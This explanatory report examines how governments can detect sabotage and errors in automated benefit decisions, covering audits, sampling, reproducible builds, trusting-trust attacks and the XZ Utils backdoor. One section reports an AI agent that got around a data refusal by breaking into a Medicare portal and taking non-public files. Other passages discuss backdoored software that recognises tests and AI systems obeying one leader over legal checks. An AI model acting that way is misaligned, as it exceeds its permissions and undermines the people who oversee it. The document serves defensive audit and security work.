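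Banerjee and Aarne think foreign states are the most likely to attack models, because they have the money, the skill and a record of sabotaging weapons programmes (as with Stuxnet) and industrial plants, though the risk of being identified restrains them. They rate insiders as moderately likely and single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. They consider criminals unlikely attackers because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. That is plausible for a general-purpose model, but a model that approves payments would offer criminals a more direct reward. All these rankings are expert judgements, since too few attacks are known to base them on statistics.

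### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI had assigned to research public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent turned to the portal after the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare refused it some non-public data. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt. The agent obtained both public and non-public files from it, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

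The known harm was small. The files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The portal was an old system, separate from Medicare's main ones. But besides reading files, the agent created a small test file on the server.

Services Australia had not noticed. It learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, which had found it only during a review of past activity.

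| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
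| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government makes it public | 97 |

The email waited almost 36 hours because staff checked that inbox once a day. Reading it sooner would have saved little time, since OpenAI had taken 54 days to notice the intrusion and another 29 to tell anyone. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests and had therefore reported another improper access to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

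On the facts made public, the Medicare incident was a malfunction of the model, and "sabotage" is probably the wrong word for it. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and nothing made public suggests that a person wanted the intrusion. No service stopped, and there is no sign that anyone received a wrong decision. The head of Hugging Face, an AI platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described a later episode involving a wiki as misalignment, meaning that an AI system fails to follow human intentions.

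Even so, the agent met a refusal and found a way around it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The portal's defenders faced much the same problem as they would with a human intruder, and in June they could not have known whether the intruder was a person or an agent. An agency should therefore treat such an intrusion as an attack and let investigators determine whether it was intentional.

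Intention also matters less if the law makes companies responsible for their agents. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no existing law, and that the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting of such incidents. The government will consider creating an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Prosecutors might then not have to prove that anyone wanted the agent to break in. Ministers plan to introduce the legislation in 2027.

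### Sabotage by the people in charge

Leaders have the authority to approve a harmful change, and they are also entitled to change policy. A minister who secretly has the fraud score raised for districts that voted against her is a saboteur, because she is deliberately making the system decide unlawfully. Openly persuading parliament to cut the housing allowance is not sabotage, even if claimants suffer.

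Forethought argues that AI could make this kind of abuse much easier. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Sufficiently advanced AI systems that obey one person could replace many of them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put presidential instructions first, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the media protest, but the AI systems take over the officials' work.

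Suppose an unlawful change needs the cooperation of 500 caseworkers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or under 1 per cent. If automation means that only three administrators need to cooperate, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.8³, or 51 per cent, even if each has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. Real colleagues influence one another, so 500 people could stay silent more often than this suggests.

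Leaders may not have to order sabotage. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the bodies able to test AI models for the US government are all in the executive branch, which also buys the models, decides on export licences for the chips that developers need, and enforces competition law. A company that depends on the executive might shape a model to suit officials without being asked, and the officials who test the model would have little reason to object. The foundation therefore wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive.

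But laws and staff still constrain leaders. Courts can strike down unlawful decisions, and officials can refuse to carry them out, resign or tell the press. Forethought accepts that there will probably be pressure for government AI to obey the law, and that the main risks it describes all depend on AI much more advanced than existed in 2025. The Emirati, South Korean and Albanian governments have deployed agents that mostly advise or assist, so leaders there still need people to do most of the work.

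Robodebt gives some support to both sides. It ran for 52 months despite objections from lawyers, staff and tribunals, but legal advice and court action eventually ended it. This suggests that existing constraints would work better against an open seizure of power than against a quiet abuse of people with little influence. The constraints will also weaken as automation removes the staff who could refuse. Before each new stage of automation, a legislature could ask how many people would still have to cooperate for an unlawful change to take effect, and whether any of them answer to someone other than the minister.

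## Detecting wrong decisions

An agency can find a wrong decision without knowing whether an accident or a saboteur caused it. It can do most of this detection with five checks, which the table lists in the order the agency should install them. The order mostly follows cost and speed. Complaints come last because staff cannot interpret them well until they have a rough idea of the true error rate from the other checks, but staff should record every complaint from the first day.

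| Check | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on totals | Sudden, large or impossible results | Errors too small to move a total | Days of programming, then time spent on false alarms |
| Test cases with known answers | Wrong rules and bad updates | False data, hidden triggers | Weeks of expert time, then upkeep whenever the law changes |
| Re-decision of random cases by people | Common errors, whatever their cause | Rare errors, and any the reviewer would also make | Ten minutes or more per case, indefinitely |
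| Independent recalculation | Wrong calculations, even in a single case | False data, and a misreading of the law that both programs share | A second system, and staff to investigate disagreements |
| Complaints and successful appeals | False facts that only the claimant can recognise | People who don't notice or don't complain | Staff to read, classify and compare cases |

### Limits on totals

A plausibility limit is a rule about what a set of results can look like. Some limits are logical: no household can receive more than the full housing allowance of 400, and the payments to all districts must add up to the national total. Others come from experience, such as a rule that triggers an alarm when refusals rise by a fifth in a week.

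An impossible vote total exposed an error in Belgium's federal election on 18 May 2003. In Schaerbeek, a municipality in Brussels, one candidate had more preference votes than the candidate's whole party list had votes. The Collège d'experts, the specialists who supervised electronic voting for Belgium's parliaments, reported in *Rapport concernant les élections du 18 mai 2003* (2003) that investigators traced the error to one polling station, fetched its ballot box and recounted the magnetic cards that held the voters' choices. The recount removed 4,096 votes from the candidate's total.

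The number 4,096 is 2¹², the value of the 13th binary digit in a computer's counter, so the count jumps by that amount if the digit flips from 0 to 1. The experts found no instruction in the program that could have caused this, and they could not reproduce the error in two days of tests. They concluded that a spontaneous flip in the computer's memory was the very probable cause. The size of the error makes this explanation convincing, but nobody proved it.

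The experts had found nothing with more elaborate checks. They had reviewed the source code, cast test votes in the polling stations they visited, and confirmed that the programs in use there were identical to the approved ones. The counting program had no cross-check. Officials noticed the error only because the list was small enough for 4,096 extra votes to look absurd. If the list had received 20,000 votes and the candidate 3,000, officials would have accepted the false total of 7,096.

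Comparing totals can also reveal an error that nobody can correct. After Belgium's elections of June 2024, the number of votes in many polling stations did not match the number of voters. At least 2,171 people had received the wrong electronic ballot, according to The Brussels Times' *'Not ruled out' that errors in electronic voting impacted Belgian election results*. Some were minors who had the right to vote only for the European Parliament. The consultancy PwC had warned the interior ministry of this weakness in April, as The Brussels Times' *Belgian elections* reports. One party lost a seat in the Flemish Parliament by fewer than 13 votes, but the parliament decided against a recount because there was too little evidence that it would be more accurate (The Brussels Times' *Belgian Elections*). The minors' ballots presumably look like anyone else's, so a recount could not pick them out.

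Limits work better on small groups than on national totals. The backdoor described earlier, which refused every claim from one district, added only 63 to about 3,500 national refusals a day. Chance typically moves that total by about 56, so no sensible national limit would catch it. But in the district, refusals rose from about seven of the 70 daily claims to all 70. An alarm that goes off when any district has half its claims refused would catch this on the first day, and would almost never go off by chance. A saboteur who knew the limit could refuse 45 per cent instead, so the agency should keep the exact limits from anyone who can change the model.

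Small errors spread across many people are harder to catch. If a million people receive 280 each on average, the tampering with 10,000 earnings records described earlier would lower total spending of 280 million by 600,000, or about 0.2 per cent.

Alarm limits are easy to set, but each false alarm takes up staff time, and staff who get too many start ignoring them. Someone independent must also be responsible for responding to alarms, since the Post Office had little reason to question the rise in its own prosecutions after it introduced Horizon.

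### Test cases with known answers

A test case is an invented claim whose correct result experts have worked out in advance. For the housing allowance, a claimant who earns 900 should receive 400, one who earns 1,400 should receive 280, and one who earns 2,400 should receive nothing. A program that deducts 50 per cent instead of 30 fails the test because it gives 200 to the claimant who earns 1,400. The agency should also test the edges of the rule, such as earnings of exactly 1,000 and around 2,333, where the payment reaches zero.

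Lawyers should work out the expected answer for each test case from the statute, not from the program's specification, which may itself be wrong. For Robodebt, one invented claimant who earned all her income between July and December would have shown that averaging her income over the year created a false debt.

The agency should run the tests on the live system after every update. *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) notes that some voting machines ran their accuracy tests on different software from that used to count the votes. It also describes a system that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes but that could hold only 3,000. The system lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to re-run part of the election. Rivest and Wack doubt that test votes cast on election day would have exposed the fault. A benefits agency therefore also needs tests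 at the volume of its busiest day.

Passing every test is weak evidence that a system has not been sabotaged. The invented claims used in testing may not contain a backdoor's trigger, and software that can recognise a test can behave correctly during it. Because the test data is invented, the tests also cannot detect errors in real data, such as an employer reporting a bonus as regular pay.

AI agents are more expensive to test. Testers need a copy of the surrounding systems, so that an agent handling an invented claim doesn't write to a real employer. They also have to repeat each test, because an agent may handle the same claim correctly one day and wrongly the next.

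### Re-deciding a random sample

In this check, people decide a random sample of real cases again, using evidence from outside the system. Suppose a share *p* of all decisions is wrong. One randomly chosen decision is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one wrong decision is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

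For a 95 per cent chance, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). For small error rates, this is close to 3 ÷ *p*. The table applies the formula to a system that has made decisions about 10 million people, with reviewers who take ten minutes per case and together check 50 cases a day.

| People with a wrong decision | Error rate | Cases needed | Reviewers' time | Days until the sample is complete |
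|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 299 | 50 hours | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours | 60 |
| 500 | 0.005% | About 59,900 | 10,000 hours | About 1,200 |

Random audits detect mass malfunction quickly but are poor at detecting targeted sabotage. Within about a week, a small team would find a sign of an error that affected 100,000 people. It would need more than three years to have the same chance of finding one of 500 people whom a saboteur had targeted.

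Even then the team might not recognise the sabotage. If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong for ordinary reasons, a sample of 59,900 contains about 600 ordinary errors and three from the sabotage. The reviewers could connect those three only if they had recorded what the affected people had in common.

If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 299 cases, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, but that could still mean almost 100,000 wrong decisions in 10 million. An audit that allows one error needs 473 cases for the same confidence. The agency should set the sample size and the number of errors allowed before it draws the cases, because adding cases whenever an error turns up lowers the confidence below 95 per cent.

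The formula also applies to repeated tests of an AI agent. If the agent mishandles a certain claim in 5 per cent of runs, testers need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once.

### Sampling by group and by severity

Checking everything in one local office saves travel and paperwork, but when errors cluster, auditors are more likely to find them by drawing a sample from all the offices. PR Foundation's *Risk-Limiting Audits* reproduces a calculation by the statistician Philip Stark for 100 precincts with 500 ballots each. The machines have misread 1,000 ballots, 2 per cent of the total, all in two precincts. Checking one whole precinct finds the problem 2 per cent of the time, while checking 500 ballots drawn from all the precincts finds it 99.996 per cent of the time.

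When wrong decisions are concentrated in one group, reviewing a few cases from every group works much better than reviewing a plain random sample. Suppose there are 500 districts of equal size, and a backdoor makes the system refuse every claim from one district, with 90 per cent of those refusals being wrong. Reviewing two random claims from each district, 1,000 in total, gives a 99 per cent chance of including at least one wrong refusal from that district. A plain random sample would need 2,557 claims for the same chance.

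This advantage disappears when the wrong decisions are a small part of every group. If a saboteur harms 500 of the 20,000 people in one district, reviewers need 119 cases from that district for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Because they don't know which district it is, they must check 119 cases from each of the 500 districts. That is 59,500 cases, about as many as a plain random sample would need. Sampling by group helps only if the auditors' groups resemble the saboteur's, so auditors should also group cases in other ways, such as by type of work, country of birth and the version of the software that decided the claim.

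Sampling by severity means checking more of the decisions that could do the most harm, such as refusals, large debts and findings of fraud. In the backdoor example, 63 of the day's 3,563 refusals are wrong because of the sabotage. Reviewers who sample only refusals need 168 cases for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these, compared with 1,663 if they sample from all decisions. They would typically find about three from the same small district, which is enough to prompt a closer look.

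Reviewers who look only at refusals will never find the false approvals a criminal creates to divert payments. An agency might therefore devote half its review effort to refusals and debts, a quarter to the largest payments, and the rest to a simple random sample of all decisions. The random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, and it means a saboteur can't count on any kind of decision escaping review.

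Nobody who might want to hide an error should be able to predict or influence which decisions are selected for review. For election audits, Lindeman and Stark (2012) recommend rolling dice to produce a starting number. A published formula turns that number into a list of ballots, and anyone can repeat the calculation. In an audit in Merced County, California, four people each supplied two digits of the starting number, so one honest participant would have been enough to stop the others from choosing the ballots. The agency should draw the sample only after the decisions are final, or an insider could correct the selected cases before the reviewers see them.

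### What the reviewer has to recognise

All these sample sizes are large enough only if reviewers recognise every wrong decision they see. If they recognise a share *r* of the wrong decisions, the chance of detecting at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *rp*)ⁿ. In the earlier example with planted cases, reviewers caught a quarter of the errors. With *r* at one quarter, detecting a 1 per cent error rate takes 1,197 cases instead of 299.

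A bigger sample cannot help if *r* is zero, as it is for misreported earnings when reviewers consult only the earnings registry. After 10,000 such reviews the agency would be very confident and still wrong. Reviewers need the payslip, which usually means contacting the claimant or her employer. A review can then take an hour or more instead of ten minutes, but 300 careful reviews are more useful than thousands that check only the registry.

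Reviewers should reach their own decision before they see the system's, because accepting a plausible answer is easier than working one out. The agency should also give some cases to two reviewers who work separately. If they disagree on 4 per cent of cases, an apparent error rate of 3 per cent in the system may mostly reflect unclear law, and someone needs to settle the right answers before counting errors.

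### A second program that recalculates every case

A separate team can write its own program from the statute, run it on the same data and compare the results for every claimant. This checks all 10 million people, so it can find the 500 whom random audits would probably miss, as long as the sabotage is in the main program and not in data that both programs use. It would also catch a memory error like the one in Schaerbeek.

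A second program written from the statute can check the first program's decisions, but it will repeat any errors caused by false data that both receive. It will also repeat a misreading of the law if both teams rely on the same legal advice. The two teams should therefore not share code, suppliers or specifications. Using a second AI model as the check is less reassuring, because different models can make the same mistakes.

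The agency has to maintain two systems for as long as the benefit exists, and investigate when they disagree. If the systems differ on 0.1 per cent of 10 million cases, staff have 10,000 disagreements to investigate, and faults in the second system will have caused many of them. For most agencies it makes sense to start by recalculating only the amounts, which follow fixed rules, and to leave judgements such as whether two people live as a couple to human reviewers.

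The Merced audit of the November 2011 elections combined recalculation with a random sample. The county's machines could not report how they had read each ballot, so officials scanned all 7,120 ballots. A doctoral student, Kai Wang, wrote his own software to read the images. He found the same winners, with a mayoral margin of 192 votes instead of the official 194. Auditors then compared 198 randomly drawn ballots by eye with his software's readings, and all matched. This gave them good evidence for the official result without having to trust either program.

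### Software independence and risk-limiting audits

Rivest and Wack proposed a standard called software independence, which a voting system meets if an undetected error or change in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. The software can still fail, but people don't have to trust it, because a failure that changes the result leaves evidence outside the software.

A touchscreen machine that keeps votes only in its own memory does not meet this standard, however often officials test it. It meets the standard if it also prints a paper record that voters can check before they leave. Rivest and Wack call a system strongly software-independent if officials can use such records to correct the result without rerunning the election, and weakly software-independent if they can only detect that something went wrong.

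Rivest and Wack consider two programs from different companies insufficient, because voters would still be relying on software to check software. The magnetic cards in Schaerbeek had a similar weakness. They exposed a counting error, but voters could read a card only with a machine, so a faulty machine might have recorded the wrong vote and displayed the right one. Rivest and Wack acknowledge that paper has limits too, since a blind voter may need software to read it aloud.

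Paper records can expose a wrong election result only if someone checks them. A risk-limiting audit checks just enough paper to support the reported result. Auditors examine ballots at random until the evidence is strong enough, and if it never is, they count all of them by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that they will stop before a full count when the reported winner actually lost. If the reported result is wrong, an audit with a risk limit of 10 per cent has at least a 90 per cent chance of correcting it.

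Lindeman and Stark give an example with 10,000 ballots, in which the reported winner has 4,000 votes and the runner-up 3,500. The margin of 500 is 5 per cent of the ballots. At a risk limit of 10 per cent, auditors who compare individual ballots with the machine's readings can stop after 96 ballots (4.8 ÷ 0.05) if all of them match.

The earlier formula gives nearly the same number. Moving one vote from the runner-up to the winner changes the margin by two, so the result can be wrong only if the machine misread at least 250 ballots, or 2.5 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them requires 1 − 0.975ⁿ ≥ 0.9, which gives 91 ballots. Lindeman and Stark's rule requires five more because it is slightly more cautious and allows for errors. If the machine has missed one vote for the runner-up, the auditors need 124 ballots instead of 96. A ballot marked for the runner-up but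 counted for the winner adds 140, because a working machine should almost never make that mistake.

The number of ballots auditors need to check depends much more on the margin than on the size of the electorate. Using a simpler method that does not need the machine's reading of each ballot, auditors could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California by checking about 97 of 13.7 million ballots. If he had won 52 per cent of the vote instead of 61.1 per cent, they would have needed to check about 3,860.

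Officials in Georgia tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards for their 2022 audit, and Stark (2023) calculated that a newer method would have needed about 1,300. None of these methods helps if someone has tampered with the paper. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without good evidence that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots.

### From votes to benefits

An election audit can stop after 96 ballots because it only has to confirm who won, and a few dozen misread votes rarely change that. A benefits agency makes millions of decisions, each of which matters to someone. It can use a sample to show that fewer than 1 per cent are wrong, but not to find out whether a particular claimant's decision is one of them.

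Benefit decisions are also harder to audit than vote counts. A paper ballot records the voter's choice before any machine counts it, so auditors can check the count by reading the ballots. There is no comparable record of the correct amount of a housing allowance, so auditors have to establish the facts and apply the law themselves. A printed copy of the decision doesn't help them check it, because the same system produced it.

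Parts of a benefit decision can still meet Rivest and Wack's standard of software independence. A claimant who receives the formula and its inputs can find arithmetic errors by redoing the calculation by hand, and can check many of the facts against documents from outside the system, such as a payslip or lease. A fraud score is harder to check because there may be no document that shows whether an honest person deserved suspicion. An agency that wants software independence should therefore base its decisions as far as possible on written rules and documented facts, and print the inputs on every notice.

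Wrong benefit decisions are easier to check and correct than wrong vote counts, because the agency knows whom each decision concerns. It can call the claimant, ask for the payslip and correct the payment without reopening anyone else's case. The secret ballot prevents officials from asking voters what they meant, which may be why Belgium could not repair its 2024 error.

The agency can also copy the audit's escalation rule by committing, before it draws a sample, to re-examine every decision of a certain kind if reviewers find more than a fixed number of errors. Managers would then find it harder to treat each error as an isolated case.

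### Complaints in a flood of AI-written text

The claimant is often the only person who can see that a fact is false, so her complaint is a benefits system's closest equivalent to a voter checking the paper record of her vote. Recalculating from the same travel records would not have revealed that the British families who lost their child benefit still lived in the UK.

Staff learn most from complaints when they record what each one is about and compare them. Suppose 5 per cent of errors lead to a useful complaint, as in the first illustration of the complaint formula. The district with the backdoor would then produce about three a day. That is too few to notice in a national total, but it would stand out within a week in the figures for one small district. Successful appeals are stronger evidence because someone has examined the case, but they arrive months later.

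AI is changing this check. It can help people notice errors and contest them, and a chatbot might well have told the woman with the misreported bonus to send in her payslip. But it also lets people produce long legal arguments with almost no effort. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) call it "agentic flooding" when AI enables a surge in the number or complexity of requests and the surge strains a service. They searched 12 countries and found 84 probable cases in 11 of them. The cause in 87 per cent of the cases was AI that easily generates legal-sounding text.

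In 90 per cent of the cases the requests were harder to handle, in 60 per cent there were more of them, and in half both were true. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed most of a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

This is good evidence that officials in many places are having the same trouble, but weaker evidence of how much of it AI has caused. Schmitz and colleagues included a case only if officials or another credible source had blamed AI, and officials can be mistaken. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those the volume began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. However, the collection would miss AI use that leaves no trace in the text. Schmitz and colleagues consider the effects so far moderate.

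British experience is similar. Complaints to councils used to be about two pages long and are now often ten times that, according to a lawyers' representative quoted in Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Guardian. Councils get no extra money for reading them. Lipson's *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports the Financial Ombudsman Service's finding that complaints citing invented laws increasingly cause delays. *Generative complaints* gives monthly figures from a dozen British complaint bodies that show a broad rise over three years, but none of the bodies seems to have formally analysed AI's part in it.

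Longer complaints can delay the detection of wrong decisions even if the number of complaints stays the same. Suppose an office receives 1,000 complaints a month and can read 2,000 pages a month. If each complaint is two pages long, the office can read them all. If each is 20 pages long, it can read only 100 a month, and the backlog grows by 900 a month. After six months 5,400 complaints are waiting, and if staff read them in order, a new complaint will wait four and a half years.

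A rise in complaints can also make the statistics misleading. If an office used to uphold 100 of 1,000 complaints and now upholds 100 of 5,000, the share upheld falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. A manager might conclude that the system had improved or that most complainants were wasting staff time, although the number of proven errors had not changed. The number of successful complaints per 100,000 decisions is a better measure, as long as staff can keep up with reading the complaints.

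An agency should not discard text just because it looks machine-written. National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* points out that using AI does not mean a complaint lacks merit, and that the problem is the extra time it takes to find the real issue. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator for information rights, takes a similar view of requests for information. ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026) announced guidance that aims to preserve access for everyone while keeping the service workable.

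Fees and limits on submissions are quick to introduce, and governments added obstacles of some kind in 14 of the 84 cases. But Schmitz and colleagues warn that such measures deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. Those people already complain least, so a fee would make wrong decisions about them even harder to detect. AI tools for sorting submissions, which governments introduced in 21 cases, keep access open but may miss the same errors as the system that made the decisions.

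A short form works better for most benefit complaints. It can have fields for the wrong figure, the correct figure and the document that shows it, with a separate space for anything else. Staff can then count complaints by cause without reading 20 pages, and a claimant who uses a chatbot has to give it a fact to work with.

The agency can also sample its complaints when it cannot read them all promptly. If staff carefully read 299 a month, chosen at random, a problem behind 1 per cent of all complaints has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. The remaining complainants still need answers, but the agency would learn of a new fault within a month instead of years later, when staff reached those complaints in the queue. Someone hiding sabotage could still dilute the sample by flooding the office with invented complaints. The agency could make that much harder by confirming that each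 complaint comes from a real claimant and by sampling complainants rather than complaints.

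## Checking for tampering and telling sabotage from error

Besides checking for wrong decisions, an agency can compare the running system with the one it approved, and may find a change before it harms anyone. Investigators can also use this comparison after a failure. If the running software is exactly what the agency approved, they can look for the cause in the data, the equipment and the approved version itself.

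### Proving what is running

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of instructions that a computer runs. Reviewers usually approve the source while the agency runs the binary, so the agency needs evidence that the binary came from the approved source.

The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. If the agency records the fingerprint of the binary it approved, a technician can calculate the installed binary's fingerprint every night and check that the two match. She should do this from a separate machine, because a saboteur who controls the server can make it report the expected value.

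A signed release also shows where a file came from. The supplier signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can check that the holder of that key signed exactly that file. This stops a stranger from swapping the file on its way to the agency, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier or a thief who has the key. The person who sabotaged XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, in 2024 had the project's signing key. Liguori (2024) therefore warned on a security mailing list, the day the sabotage became public, against trusting even the older releases on the project's website.

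A stronger check is to build the software again. A build is reproducible if independent people who compile the same source get the same binary, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as a time stamp in the file. Once developers have removed these, any remaining difference needs an explanation. Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, began requiring reproducible builds in May 2026. According to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026), its software now blocks new packages that can't be reproduced from the next release, and also blocks updates that make an existing package unreproducible.

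Reproducible builds protect users only if someone actually rebuilds the software. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that independent verifiers must compare their builds with the published files, and that installation software must warn users or refuse the file when they differ. Very few such verifiers exist, but they can catch accidental faults as well as tampering. In *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2024) report that their own verifier led them to an unnoticed packaging fault that affected the security of 16 packages. Government buyers can also insist on being able to rebuild the software they buy. According to *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025), some federal contracts require suppliers to hand over source code so that agencies can build and verify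 the software themselves.

The rebuild has to start from the right source. The XZ project's release archive differed from its public source code, so a perfect rebuild from the archive would have reproduced the sabotage. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) examined about 61 Debian packages on which popular server software depends. Only ten used the archive that the hosting site generates automatically from the public source, and the researchers could not identify where the code for nine had come from.

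To close this gap, Lins and colleagues suggest a public log that records, for every release, the binary's fingerprint and the exact version of the source. A verifier can rebuild the binary from that source and compare the fingerprints. The real developer can also check the log for releases she didn't make, which would reveal that someone had stolen her key.

An agency needs a similar log of changes to its own rules, software and permissions, one that its administrators cannot rewrite. To ensure this, each entry can include the fingerprint of the previous one, and the state auditor can keep a daily copy of the latest fingerprint. An administrator who alters an old entry then has to recalculate every later fingerprint, and the new ones will not match the auditor's copies. The auditor still cannot tell from the log whether an entry was true when it was written, or whether someone made a change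 without recording it.

### Thompson's argument and Wheeler's answer

All of this assumes that the compiler translates faithfully. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed why that assumption can fail. His argument has three steps.

A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, along with any amount of extra material.

The second concerns compilers. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that each version compiles the next. Thompson's example was the vertical tab, a character whose number, 11, he first had to write into the compiler's source. After compiling that version, he could delete the number from the source, and later versions still produced the right character because each binary passed the number on to the next. A binary can therefore contain something that no longer appears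 in the source.

Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a password of his own. A second change made the compiler insert both changes into any new compiler it compiled. He could then restore the compiler's original source code. Someone who read every line would find nothing wrong, and recompiling everything would not remove the extra password.

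Thompson tried the method on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, but it isn't clear whether anyone caught him. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) says that nobody ever detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes and a weaker source, says that a colleague noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself.

Wheeler's answer is to bring in a second compiler. Suppose an agency wants to check compiler A, which supposedly comes from source code S. It finds an unrelated compiler, T, and takes these steps:

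1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. This shows only that A can reproduce itself, which a tampered compiler can also do.
2. Compile S with T, and call the result B. The file will look different from A because T translates differently, but if S really is A's source code, B should behave exactly as A does.
3. Compile S with B, and call the result C. Since B should do the same work as A, C should be identical to A, bit for bit.

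If A contains anything that S does not, C will differ from A, because the agency never used A to make B or C. Compiler T only has to be free of tampering that would affect this source in the same way, so a saboteur would have to have altered both compilers to avoid detection. An old compiler on a different type of computer is a good choice for T, since its makers could hardly have prepared for software that did not exist yet. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, for example if A's output depends on something random or if T interprets part of S differently.

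A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source, but the source may itself contain sabotage, so somebody still has to read it. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that tampering can persist in an ordinary build tool as well as in a compiler. In their experiment, it reached all but one of the 3,791 programs they ran, and no functional test failed. Wheeler's method and ordinary rebuilding both miss such tampering if both sides of the comparison use the same altered tool.

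The second build should therefore use a different compiler, different tools and a different operating system. Wheeler had similarly recommended treating all the software on a suspect machine as the thing to check. Another approach is to reduce what people have to take on trust. Malka and colleagues describe how the GNU Guix project starts from a binary of a few hundred bytes and builds the rest of its tools from readable source.

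Few benefits agencies will ever check their own compilers, and they probably shouldn't, because a saboteur with access to the fraud threshold can change that much more easily than the compiler. But a national cybersecurity body could check the common compilers once on behalf of every ministry and publish their fingerprints. Wheeler notes that a trusted checker could do the same for commercial software without publishing the source code.

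### XZ Utils and the half-second delay

Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils alone, as an unpaid hobby. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements and later became joint maintainer. On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

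Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the Postgres database, exposed the backdoor 34 days later. He was measuring the speed of some software, not looking for sabotage, and wanted little else running on his computer. He noticed that the program that handles remote logins was using a surprising amount of processing power, even on attempts that failed immediately because the username was wrong. He traced the extra work to the compression library, then remembered an odd error message from automated tests a few weeks earlier, after an update.

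A failed login took 0.299 seconds before the update and 0.807 seconds after it, according to Freund's public report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). The sabotaged version had reached some test versions of Linux and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which updates continuously. Freund seems to have found the backdoor before anyone used it, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*. Commenting as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, he wrote that the discovery "Really required a lot of coincidences".

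This case does not prove that open scrutiny works. Freund's skill and his access to the code mattered, but the saboteur could have avoided the delay with more careful programming. No one can estimate from this case how often such attempts fail, because the successful ones stay hidden.

Government systems probably have fewer chances of such luck. Suppose each engineer who works on an affected machine has a 0.1 per cent chance of investigating a half-second delay. With 1,000 engineers, the chance that at least one investigates is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If a ministry runs its own system with 20 engineers, the chance is 2 per cent.

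The ministry can make up some of the difference by recording the time and processing power that routine operations use before and after every update. A program could have flagged Freund's delay the first time it occurred. Somebody also needs the time and permission to follow up small anomalies, even though most turn out to be nothing.

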